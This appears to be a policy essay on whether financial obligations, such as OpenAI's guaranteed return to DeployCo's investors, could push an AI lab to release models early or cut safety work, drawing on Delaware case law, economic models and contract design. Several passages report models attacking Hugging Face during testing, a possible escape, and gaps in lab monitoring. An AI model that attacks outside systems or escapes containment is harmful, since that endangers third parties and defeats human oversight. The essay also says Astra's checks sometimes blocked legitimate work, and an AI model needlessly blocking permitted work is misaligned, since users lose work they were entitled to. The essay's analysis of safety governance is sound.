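| Revenue targets | Some of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue; nobody has reported targets for DeployCo | That a lab would release a model early to meet a target |
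| Early access for customers | Three people told Reuters in March that OpenAI was offering it | That the final contract includes it, or that access starts before testing ends |
| Staff moving to customer work | OpenAI was lending DeployCo engineers in July | That any of them had worked on safety |
| Preparing for a share listing | OpenAI filed in June; the Financial Times reported that it broke up a safety team to streamline before listing, which OpenAI disputes | That the listing affected a release |

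The dispute over the safety team is the closest any report comes to linking OpenAI's finances to its safety work. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for each kind of risk reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

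Both accounts describe senior staff separately responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether a single team still looks at the risks together. A reorganisation like this could weaken safety work if nobody notices dangers that span several areas, or strengthen it if specialists work more closely with the people building the models. OpenAI delayed Astra within days of the reported change, so any harm to safety work was not immediately obvious.

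Early access is hard to judge because it can also be a safety measure. The Preparedness Framework lists "trusted customer relationships" among the ways to prevent misuse, along with releasing a model to gradually larger groups. OpenAI did this with Astra, giving a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. If a private equity firm's companies got a model early under similar checks, OpenAI might learn about problems before releasing it to everyone else.

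A customer could get access because a contract promised it, even if OpenAI had not vetted the customer or finished its tests. The framework requires safeguards for High-capability models before "external deployment", but does not make clear whether a preview for a few customers counts. A promised date would give OpenAI more reason to exploit this ambiguity. If 20 companies were expecting a model on March 1 and tests were running two weeks late, OpenAI could call their access a trial and still meet the date.

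Moving researchers from safety testing to customer installations would affect safety more slowly, by leaving fewer people to test the next model. But DeployCo has bought two firms with their own engineers, so it needs fewer of OpenAI's staff. Installing models at a bank also requires rather different skills from testing whether a model could help make a weapon.

Financial pressure could also lead a lab to cut back on safety monitoring after a release. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If monitoring customers' use took the same proportion, only about 83 of every 100 units of computing power would be left to serve customers. OpenAI describes the computing power actually used to monitor Astra's customers as significant but gives no figure. When computing power is scarce, reducing monitoring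 would free more of it for customers, which would raise revenue immediately without changing any release date. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this.

Most DeployCo projects would probably not need a new safety review. OpenAI's safety framework covers a change to how customers can use an existing model, such as letting them retrain it, only if the change makes its earlier safety reports out of date. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Connecting an approved model to an insurer's claims system would probably not require a new review, so checking that installation would be left mostly to DeployCo and the insurer.

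### What an observer could check

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing each major model. That lets outsiders look for some signs of pressure, though each sign could have an innocent explanation.

- **Shorter testing.** Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first warned that it might be Critical. If the next such model takes ten days, OpenAI may be hurrying, or it may be reusing safeguards it built for Astra. The time between the final version of a model and its release would be a better measure, but labs rarely publish it.
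- **Thresholds that change near a payment or listing date.** OpenAI's new framework may well appear close to its share listing, because it was working on both in the summer of 2026. The timing alone would therefore prove little. It would be more worrying if the new version let OpenAI release a model that the old one would have held back.
- **Exceptions for early-access customers.** An observer would need to know who had the model before its release and which tests OpenAI had finished by then. A lab could publish the number of such customers without naming them.
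- **Overruled safety staff.** OpenAI records the advisory group's recommendations and lets employees ask for a summary, but it has not promised to publish cases in which the chief executive rejected one. Outsiders would probably learn of them only from an employee, a regulator or a court.
- **Less monitoring after release.** A fall in the share of use that a lab monitors could save money, though better tools might also catch the same problems with less computing power.

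DeployCo's investors can reportedly leave in 2031, so the guarantee is most likely to cause such changes in the year or two before then. Changes in 2026 would more likely result from OpenAI's losses, its competitors or its listing.

### Why customers might pay for safety

Competition could also reward a careful lab. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that competition will lead labs to neglect safety, and that fear of antitrust law stops them from agreeing to pause together. But he accepts that a lab may profit from safety if customers demand it or if the lab fears expensive regulation.

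In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when customers would pay for safety. The paper considers a lab that sells a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the bad publicity or the fine. The lab bears neither directly, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

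The lab first decides how much safety work to do, then negotiates a price with each business. The businesses can add safety work of their own before they compete for customers. Each unit a business sells costs it

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the lab's safety work and k is the business's own safety work. The number b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly safety work reduces them. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained model. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because the lab's general training helps each business less than training on that business's own data.

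Each business wants a certain total amount of safety and adds whatever the lab has not provided. For example, suppose there are ten businesses, each wants a total of 8, a unit of safety work costs the same for everyone, and ρ is one half, so the lab's safety work is worth its square root to each business. If the lab collects half of what each business gains from using the model, it stops at 6.25 units of safety work. Those units are worth 2.5 to each business, so each adds 5.5 of its own.

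The whole group would do better if the lab did 25 units of work. That work would be worth 5 to each business, which would then have to add only 3. All ten businesses would be as safe as before, but total spending would fall from about 60 to 54. These totals leave out the lab's first unit of work, which comes with the basic model. The lab stops before 25 units because it pays the whole cost of the extra work and gets only part of the benefit.

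In this example the lab does too little on safety, but its business customers make up the difference and end up no less safe. Safety can fall short when the lab does so much that the businesses add nothing, because then nobody fills any remaining gap. Competition also helps, because each business spends more on safety than would be best for their combined profits in order to take sales from the others.

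The result also depends on how the lab charges. The figure of 6.25 units applies when the businesses pay a subscription on top of the cost of running the model. If they paid by volume instead, and their products were moderately similar, the lab would do about 4.1 units. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from volume pricing.

Tsoy also considers several competing labs and finds that competition lowers the prices they can charge but leaves their safety work unchanged, as long as customers find it somewhat difficult to switch. This challenges the idea that competition between labs must make their models less safe.

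But the model has no release date. The lab does its safety work once, before it sells anything, and loses nothing by taking longer. The model therefore cannot show whether a lab would wait in the earlier release example, where the lab loses sales if it tests for longer. The model also assumes that customers know how much safety work the lab has done, which is often hard to tell from outside. The businesses in the model are all alike, and none gains enough from AI to drive the others out of the market.

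The most important limit of Tsoy's model is that it excludes catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, fairly small failures such as bad advice or offensive answers, while the Preparedness Framework covers attacks that could kill thousands. A bank would pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay for proof that the chatbot cannot help a stranger attack a power station.

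Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards against that kind of harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. False alarms disrupt the customer's work, while most of the benefit of the checks goes to people who might otherwise have been attacked. A lab could loosen the checks to please its business customers. OpenAI wrote that it expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, though better checks could also reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through.

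The argument that customers will demand safety is stronger for DeployCo's ordinary installations, because the private equity firms own many of the intended customers and the guarantee would not cover those companies' losses from a faulty installation.

### Liability and California's suit

The law can make a lab pay for harm that its customers would ignore. Tsoy finds that the effect of a new rule depends on whether it adds to the total that the lab and its customers pay for accidents or only shifts payment between them. If a court made the lab pay half of what its customers already pay, the lab would raise its prices to match and do the same amount of safety work. If the lab had to pay for harm that nobody had paid for before, it would usually do more safety work. The exception is harm that safety work can hardly reduce, because the extra cost then mainly makes the model less profitable,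 which leaves less reason to invest in it.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Hugging Face was the victim of an OpenAI experiment and had not bought the models that attacked it. Customers have little reason to pay a lab to prevent this kind of harm, so a successful suit could add to a lab's costs in the way Tsoy describes.

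The attack happened during testing, however, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI releases models too early. More weeks of the same testing would not have prevented it and might have created more chances for an escape. If California wins, labs will have a stronger reason to isolate and monitor the models they test. That could delay releases, as it did with Astra.

OpenAI's account could help either side. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, and it has acknowledged that it was not monitoring every test in which models could use tools. California could argue that OpenAI already had the means to prevent the attack. OpenAI could argue that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and tightened its controls quickly afterwards.

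Lawsuits can take years, so a lab that urgently needs cash may care more about next quarter's sales than about a possible judgment in 2029. A suit matters sooner if the lab is preparing to go public. A company selling shares to the public in the United States has to disclose important legal cases, and investors will offer less for the shares if they think it might lose.

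## Board duties and contract terms that let a release wait

A board that wants to hold back a model may have to find money to pay investors at the same time. Its freedom to wait depends on what those investors can force the company to do. The courts of Delaware, where OpenAI and most other large American companies are registered, have developed the law on this mainly in disputes over preferred shares.

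Preferred shareholders often have a redemption right and a liquidation preference. A redemption right lets them make the company buy back their shares after an agreed number of years, at a price the contract sets. A liquidation preference entitles them to a set sum before ordinary shareholders get anything, but only when the company closes or someone buys it. DeployCo's investors reportedly have something closer to a redemption right, since they can exit on a known date.

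J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, decided the three cases below. None involved an AI lab, though one of the companies did much the same work as DeployCo.

### ThoughtWorks: a valuable company with no spare cash

ThoughtWorks writes custom software for other businesses. In 2000, a group of investment funds paid $26.6 million for preferred shares in the company that earned 9% a year. The company and its investors expected it to go public within a year or two. If it didn't, the investors could require the company to redeem their preferred shares after five years, "for cash out of any funds legally available".

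Then the dot-com bubble burst. By 2005, redeeming all the preferred shares would have cost about $43 million. A bank approached 45 possible lenders for ThoughtWorks, and the best offer was $20 million. After a further dispute, the board began meeting every quarter with its advisers to work out how much money the company could spare. ThoughtWorks redeemed $4.1 million of shares over sixteen quarters, while the funds' claim grew to $66.9 million.

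The funds argued that "funds legally available" meant surplus, roughly the amount by which a company's net assets exceed the capital it must keep for its creditors. Their expert put the surplus at $68 million to $137 million. Laster (2010) rejected the argument in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*. He ruled that "funds" means cash the company has or can readily raise, and that the company may pay it out only if doing so breaks no law and doesn't make it insolvent. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, the court found that the funds would have lost even under their own definition, so it left the meaning of the phrase open.

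An ordinary redemption right therefore doesn't oblige a company to raise cash at any price. A lab that owed its investors nothing beyond that right could hold back a model, conclude that it had little cash to spare, and pay later. Courts give a lot of weight to a board's estimate of what the company can spare if the directors made it carefully and in good faith. ThoughtWorks had good reasons to keep some cash, since its clients could cancel with as little as fifteen days' notice and tended to drop its consultants before laying off their own staff. DeployCo may well face the same problem in a recession.

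### Trados: a sale that left ordinary shareholders nothing

Trados made translation software. Its venture capital investors held preferred shares with a liquidation preference that grew by 8% a year. Sales were rising, but too slowly for the investors, and in 2004 their representatives on the board began looking for a buyer.

A competitor, SDL, bought Trados in 2005 for $60 million. The preference had reached $57.9 million by then, which would have left $2.1 million for ordinary shareholders. But the board had promised managers a bonus for completing a sale, even one that gave ordinary shareholders nothing. The managers received $7.8 million and the preferred shareholders received $52.2 million, which left nothing for ordinary shareholders.

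An ordinary shareholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going rather than selling it. Laster (2013) agreed in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* that directors who have a choice should generally favour the residual claimants, as long as they keep the company's promises to everyone else. Six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest, so they had to prove that the sale was "entirely fair", the strictest test in Delaware law.

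The directors passed the test, although they had not followed a fair process. The defence's expert valued Trados at $51.9 million if it stayed independent and its business plan went well, which was less than the preference. Trados could probably have survived, but it had no realistic chance of growing fast enough to leave anything for ordinary shareholders. Because their shares were already worthless, the sale did not make them worse off.

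DeployCo's floor grows more than twice as fast as the Trados investors' preference did, so DeployCo would have to perform much better than Trados to outgrow its floor. But the Trados investors could collect only because the directors decided to sell, whereas DeployCo's investors can collect by waiting until 2031.

The duty to favour residual claimants also does not guarantee caution. In the earlier release example, the owners of an indebted lab did better by releasing early if investors had no recourse, so directors who considered only those owners' returns would not wait.

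### ODN: saving up for the redemption date

ODN Holding earned advertising revenue from web addresses that people often typed by mistake. Oak Hill, a private equity firm that controlled ODN's board, invested $150 million in 2008 and could ask for its money back starting in February 2013.

Oak Hill wanted cash from its investments partly because it hoped to raise a new fund. In the autumn of 2011, about sixteen months before the redemption date, its team decided that ODN should build up cash. ODN sold two of its four businesses in January 2012 and kept the proceeds. It paid Oak Hill $45 million in March 2013, then sold its most important business and paid another $40 million in 2014. ODN's annual revenue fell from $141 million in 2011 to $11 million in 2015, according to Mondaq's *Hsu v. DON Holding Corp. And The Rights Of (UN)preferred Stockholders*.

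Frederick Hsu, one of the founders, sued. The defendants replied that a contract required ODN to redeem the shares, but the court let most of the case proceed in 2017, according to Potter Anderson's *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp*. Laster reasoned that directors can still choose whether to keep a binding contract, because the company can break it and pay damages if that would cost less, which lawyers call efficient breach. *Delaware's Most Recent Thinking on the Preferred-Common Conflict* (2017) explains that ODN's contract also required the board to take only those reasonable steps to raise the money that were consistent with its duties to shareholders.

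In *The Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. Oak Hill Capital Partners III, L.P.*, Laster (2020) ruled for the defendants after a ten-day trial. The court found that Oak Hill had pursued its own interest but that the result was entirely fair. Competition, above all from Google, had caused ODN's decline. Reinvesting the cash would not have earned enough to benefit ordinary shareholders, and the directors did not have to pursue a strategy that was unlikely to succeed.

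For an AI lab, the timing of the board's decisions matters more than the verdict. Laster pointed out that once the redemption date arrived, even a fully independent board could have withheld little from Oak Hill. The important decisions came earlier, while ODN was choosing whether to invest its cash or save it. For a lab with a payment due in May 2031, the equivalent period would start around the beginning of 2030, so an observer who looked only at the last few weeks would miss most of the pressure.

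Three ODN officers were also due bonuses once redemptions reached $75 million, and each eventually received $587,184. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hsu v. ODN Holding* (2017) sets out Hsu's allegation that they first told the board ODN needed a $10 million cash reserve, then decided $2 million was enough after Oak Hill asked for a payment that would leave only $5 million. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Summary and Key Takeways from Frederic Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2020) advises companies to take care over such bonuses. A lab's managers might similarly lower their estimate of how much testing a model needs if their pay depended on paying investors by a set date.

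### Why a guarantee is harder to postpone

The ThoughtWorks investors lost because they held preferred shares, which are equity and, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in the ODN case, carry no guaranteed right to payment. OpenAI's guarantee would give DeployCo's investors that right. If DeployCo couldn't pay, they would be OpenAI's creditors, and OpenAI's board could not delay payment on the grounds that cash was short or a model needed more tests. The legal limits on a company buying back its own shares would probably not help either, since OpenAI would be paying a debt or buying shares in DeployCo rather than its own.

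A lot depends on how the guarantee is drafted. If OpenAI promised only that DeployCo would meet its redemption obligations, and DeployCo owed nothing until it had funds available, OpenAI could argue that it owed nothing yet either. Lawyers for large private equity firms would normally try to rule out that defence.

Efficient breach does little to help a debtor, because a company that refuses to pay $9 billion still owes $9 billion, plus interest and legal costs. In a 2024 decision on Columbia Pipeline, Laster reviewed nearly forty years of cases in which directors' duties conflicted with contracts, and discussed the general primacy of contract law. *Chancery Provides a Scholarly Analysis of a Comparison Between Fiduciary Duties* (2024) summarises the decision, which the Delaware Supreme Court later reversed on other grounds.

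A promise to deliver a model by a certain date is easier to break. Suppose a customer would lose $50 million if the model came three months late. If the lab expected an unsafe release to cost it more than that, it would be better off missing the date and compensating the customer. A court would be much more likely to award the customer money than to order the lab to release a model that had not passed its tests.

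The duties of DeployCo's managers also depend on its legal form. The Next Web calls it a Delaware-domiciled joint venture, which could mean a limited liability company. The owners of such a company can agree to waive its managers' fiduciary duties, but not the obligation to carry out the agreement in good faith. If DeployCo's owners waived those duties, a suit like Hsu's might fail at the outset. The waiver could let managers save cash for the private equity firms or let OpenAI run DeployCo for its own benefit.

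OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose, and the interests of other people its conduct materially affects. They can therefore delay a model to protect outsiders and say openly that shareholders will earn less as a result. This duty would support a delay whenever the harm it prevented to outsiders exceeded its cost to the lab.

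Directors of an ordinary company could often reach the same decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, so the directors could argue that avoiding an accident was good for shareholders in the long run. The special duty is also hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and they generally must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by a model can't sue under this law. OpenAI's public purpose may help it delay a release, but it must still pay its debts on time.

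### Stopping the growth of the floor

Board duties won't postpone the payment, so any flexibility has to come from the contract. A clause could stop the guaranteed minimum return from growing while the lab holds back a model for documented safety reasons.

Suppose OpenAI declared a six-month hold in DeployCo's first year. The investors' $4 billion claim would normally grow by about $0.34 billion in that time. With the clause, OpenAI would save that amount at the investors' expense. Their loss would compound to about $0.69 billion by 2031.

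| | No pause | Six-month pause, exit after five years | Six-month pause, exit six months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor at exit | $8.96 billion | $8.26 billion | $8.96 billion |
| Investors' guaranteed return | 17.5% a year | 15.6% a year | 15.8% a year |

If DeployCo is worth more than $31.4 billion when the investors leave after five years, the pause costs them nothing, because their shares are worth more than the full floor.

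Investors would probably ask for a higher rate in return. If they were certain of a six-month hold and the exit date stayed the same, they would need 19.6% a year to end up with the same guaranteed sum. If they put the chance of that hold at one in four, about 18% would be enough on average. The concession would therefore cost little to investors who expect long holds to be rare.

But the clause would do little to make waiting affordable, because OpenAI's ordinary cash burn during a delay would far exceed the saving. It would help more if it also moved the exit date and if the hold came shortly before the payment was due.

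A lab could abuse the clause by declaring a hold on a model that was late for commercial reasons or that it never meant to release. Investors would therefore want a limit on total hold time and an outsider to confirm each hold. They might also accept holds only on models that DeployCo needs, since they have little reason to pay for delays unrelated to their investment.

No deal is known to contain such a clause. Amazon's contract with OpenAI may come closest, since it postponed Amazon's duty to pay during a secret "Specified Event". ODN's contract was more favorable to the company in one respect, because the redemption price did not grow while ODN raised the money. But when ODN asked for more time in 2012, Oak Hill wanted 12% a year on whatever remained unpaid and ODN offered 2%, a difference of $10 million a year on $100 million.

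Oak Hill eventually agreed to wait for the rest, but kept the right to change its mind on thirty days' notice. According to Laster, ODN could not borrow while that threat remained. Before it signs the deal, a lab should therefore negotiate a pause that investors can't cancel.

### Paying in shares or only from the venture

If OpenAI could pay the guarantee in its own shares, it would not need to find $9 billion in cash. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, issuing $8.96 billion in new shares would dilute existing owners by about 0.7%. At $250 billion, the dilution would be about 3.5%, which would be painful for them.

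Investors would want shares they could sell quickly, and probably a discount. With a 10% discount, OpenAI would have to give them shares worth almost $10 billion. A private lab could also overstate the value of its shares and hand over too few. A market price would be fairer, but if the contract used the price on a single day, the lab would have a reason to announce an impressive model just before that day. Using an average price over several months would weaken that incentive.

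Companies commonly use convertible notes, as Anthropic has, to settle debts in shares, though the lender usually decides whether to convert. ThoughtWorks had promised cash, but Laster noted that a company with a large surplus and no cash can lawfully redeem shares with other property. A more flexible contract might therefore have ended that dispute sooner.

OpenAI could instead limit the investors' recourse to DeployCo. OpenAI would then not have to pay them if DeployCo failed, and it could decide on its next model without considering their claim. The investors would take more risk. If they thought DeployCo had a 20% chance of being unable to pay anything, they would need a promised return of about 22.9% a year to match the expected payment from a guaranteed 17.5%.

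Preferred investors can usually claim payment only from the company they invested in, as in ThoughtWorks, Trados and ODN, and Anthropic reportedly offered no guarantee for Ode. This arrangement has a serious drawback because it brings back risk shifting inside the venture, where teams decide how carefully to install models in hospitals or banks. OpenAI could also take money out of DeployCo by charging it more for models. Investors would want the right to approve those prices, and an outside check on installations would protect customers.

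### Dates, milestones and secrecy

Exit dates are negotiable. ThoughtWorks first offered redemption after seven years, in twelve quarterly instalments. The funds asked for four years, and the two sides settled on five, with an exception for cash that ThoughtWorks needed as working capital.

A later payment date can be expensive if the floor keeps growing. At 17.5% a year, DeployCo's investors would be owed about $12.4 billion after seven years, compared with $8.96 billion after five. A lab could manage the five-year sum much more easily in twelve equal quarterly instalments of about $0.75 billion, before interest, than in a single payment. Investors would probably ask for interest on the unpaid balance and the right to demand all of it at once if the lab missed an instalment.

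Flexible payment dates can lead to disputes over when a delay is allowed. ThoughtWorks tried to use its working capital exception year after year, until a court ruled that it covered only 2005. A lab could likewise keep delaying payment under a clause that postponed it "during safety testing", since a large lab is always testing something. The contract would need to specify which models it covers, what starts a delay and how long the delay can last.

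Leaving revenue and release milestones out of the contract would remove a more direct reason to hurry. The public reports mention no such milestones for DeployCo, though some of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue. Investors who gave up milestones would want other ways to check that their money was producing results, such as audited accounts, a board seat or regular figures on completed installations.

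The parties could still reintroduce a milestone in another form, for example in a manager's bonus, as happened at ODN. A promise to use "reasonable efforts" to keep the venture supplied with the newest models might also look harmless in the contract but become an argument for an early release when the models were late. A better clause would expressly provide that a safety delay does not breach it.

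The last protection is to publish the guarantee. Delaware corporations generally put the terms of preferred shares in their public charters, but limited liability companies and guarantors can keep their agreements private. Amazon and Anthropic have published contracts with labs or suppliers, but they blacked out the milestones that would show whether the money depended on a release.

Investors would probably want to keep prices confidential and might ask for control over what the lab publishes. They would have a legitimate reason, since competitors could exploit a known payment date. A separate risk is that the lab could publish the headline return and hide the events that bring payment forward. At a minimum, outsiders need to know the payment amount, the date, the guarantor and any event that changes the date.

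### A windfall clause

Some researchers propose changing what labs compete for. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Under the clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that this promise could also make AI development safer.

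They start from an earlier model of a race. Each company has some capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the one with the highest capability minus safety. If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the winner's safety is

Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and e measures how bad a company thinks it would be for a rival to win, compared with a disaster. If e is 0.8, a rival's victory seems 80% as bad as a disaster. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, but companies that hate losing leave each other less room for it.

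A windfall clause makes losing less bad, because the winner keeps less. If companies promise a share τ of the prize, and consider money going to the chosen causes w times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies e by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

Suppose Δ is 0.2, e is 0.8 and w is 0.2. With no clause, the winner's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Safety rises to 0.45 if the companies promise half the prize, and to 1 if they promise 80% of it.

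Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from signing too, especially when the race is dangerous. But the clause they design takes effect only if every competitor signs. They also acknowledge that a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that companies would keep a windfall clause. Its old profit caps resembled one, since returns above them were to go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI removed them while they still had years to run. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would seldom want to withdraw, but their result assumes that all competitors have signed, and no other major lab had adopted OpenAI's caps.

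The model also describes a race for a single prize rather than a shortage of cash. DeployCo's floor costs OpenAI money when the venture does badly, while a windfall clause takes effect only when a lab makes extremely large profits. A lab with profits that large could easily pay $9 billion, but a lab short of cash in 2031 would have no windfall to share and would still owe the investors on the same date.

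### Telling investors about AI risk

Standardised risk disclosure could work at ordinary levels of profit. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that companies report AI risks in a common format, so that investors, insurers, auditors and large buyers could compare companies and favour the safer ones. The paper does not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

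They value an AI investment as

E − λσ

where E is its expected return, σ is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a model has an expected return of 100 and a σ of 40. More testing would cost 5 and reduce σ to 20. For an investor with a λ of 0.5, the model is worth 80 without the tests and 85 with them, so the investor would want the lab to wait. But the investor has to know about the tests, which is the case for disclosure.

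An investor with a λ of 0.1 would value the same model at 96 without the tests and 93 with them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that λ tends to be low when investors are excited about AI, so disclosure may have the least effect when a lab can raise money most easily. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the company has to pay for it.

DeployCo's investors have even less reason to read such a report because they are guaranteed a minimum return. Buyers of OpenAI's ordinary shares have no such guarantee, so they would be a better audience.

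Insurers might respond more strongly, because they pay when something goes wrong. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how higher premiums led commercial property owners to make improvements such as new roofs. An insurer could similarly charge a lab more for releasing a model before an outside test. But insurers find AI models hard to assess, and thousands of businesses may depend on the same one, so a single fault could produce many claims at once.

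Disclosure would be more useful if it listed a lab's large payments alongside its testing plans. A shareholder could then ask in 2029 how OpenAI would pay DeployCo's investors if its next model were six months late. OpenAI would have two years to save the cash, arrange a loan or negotiate a later date before the payment came due in 2031.
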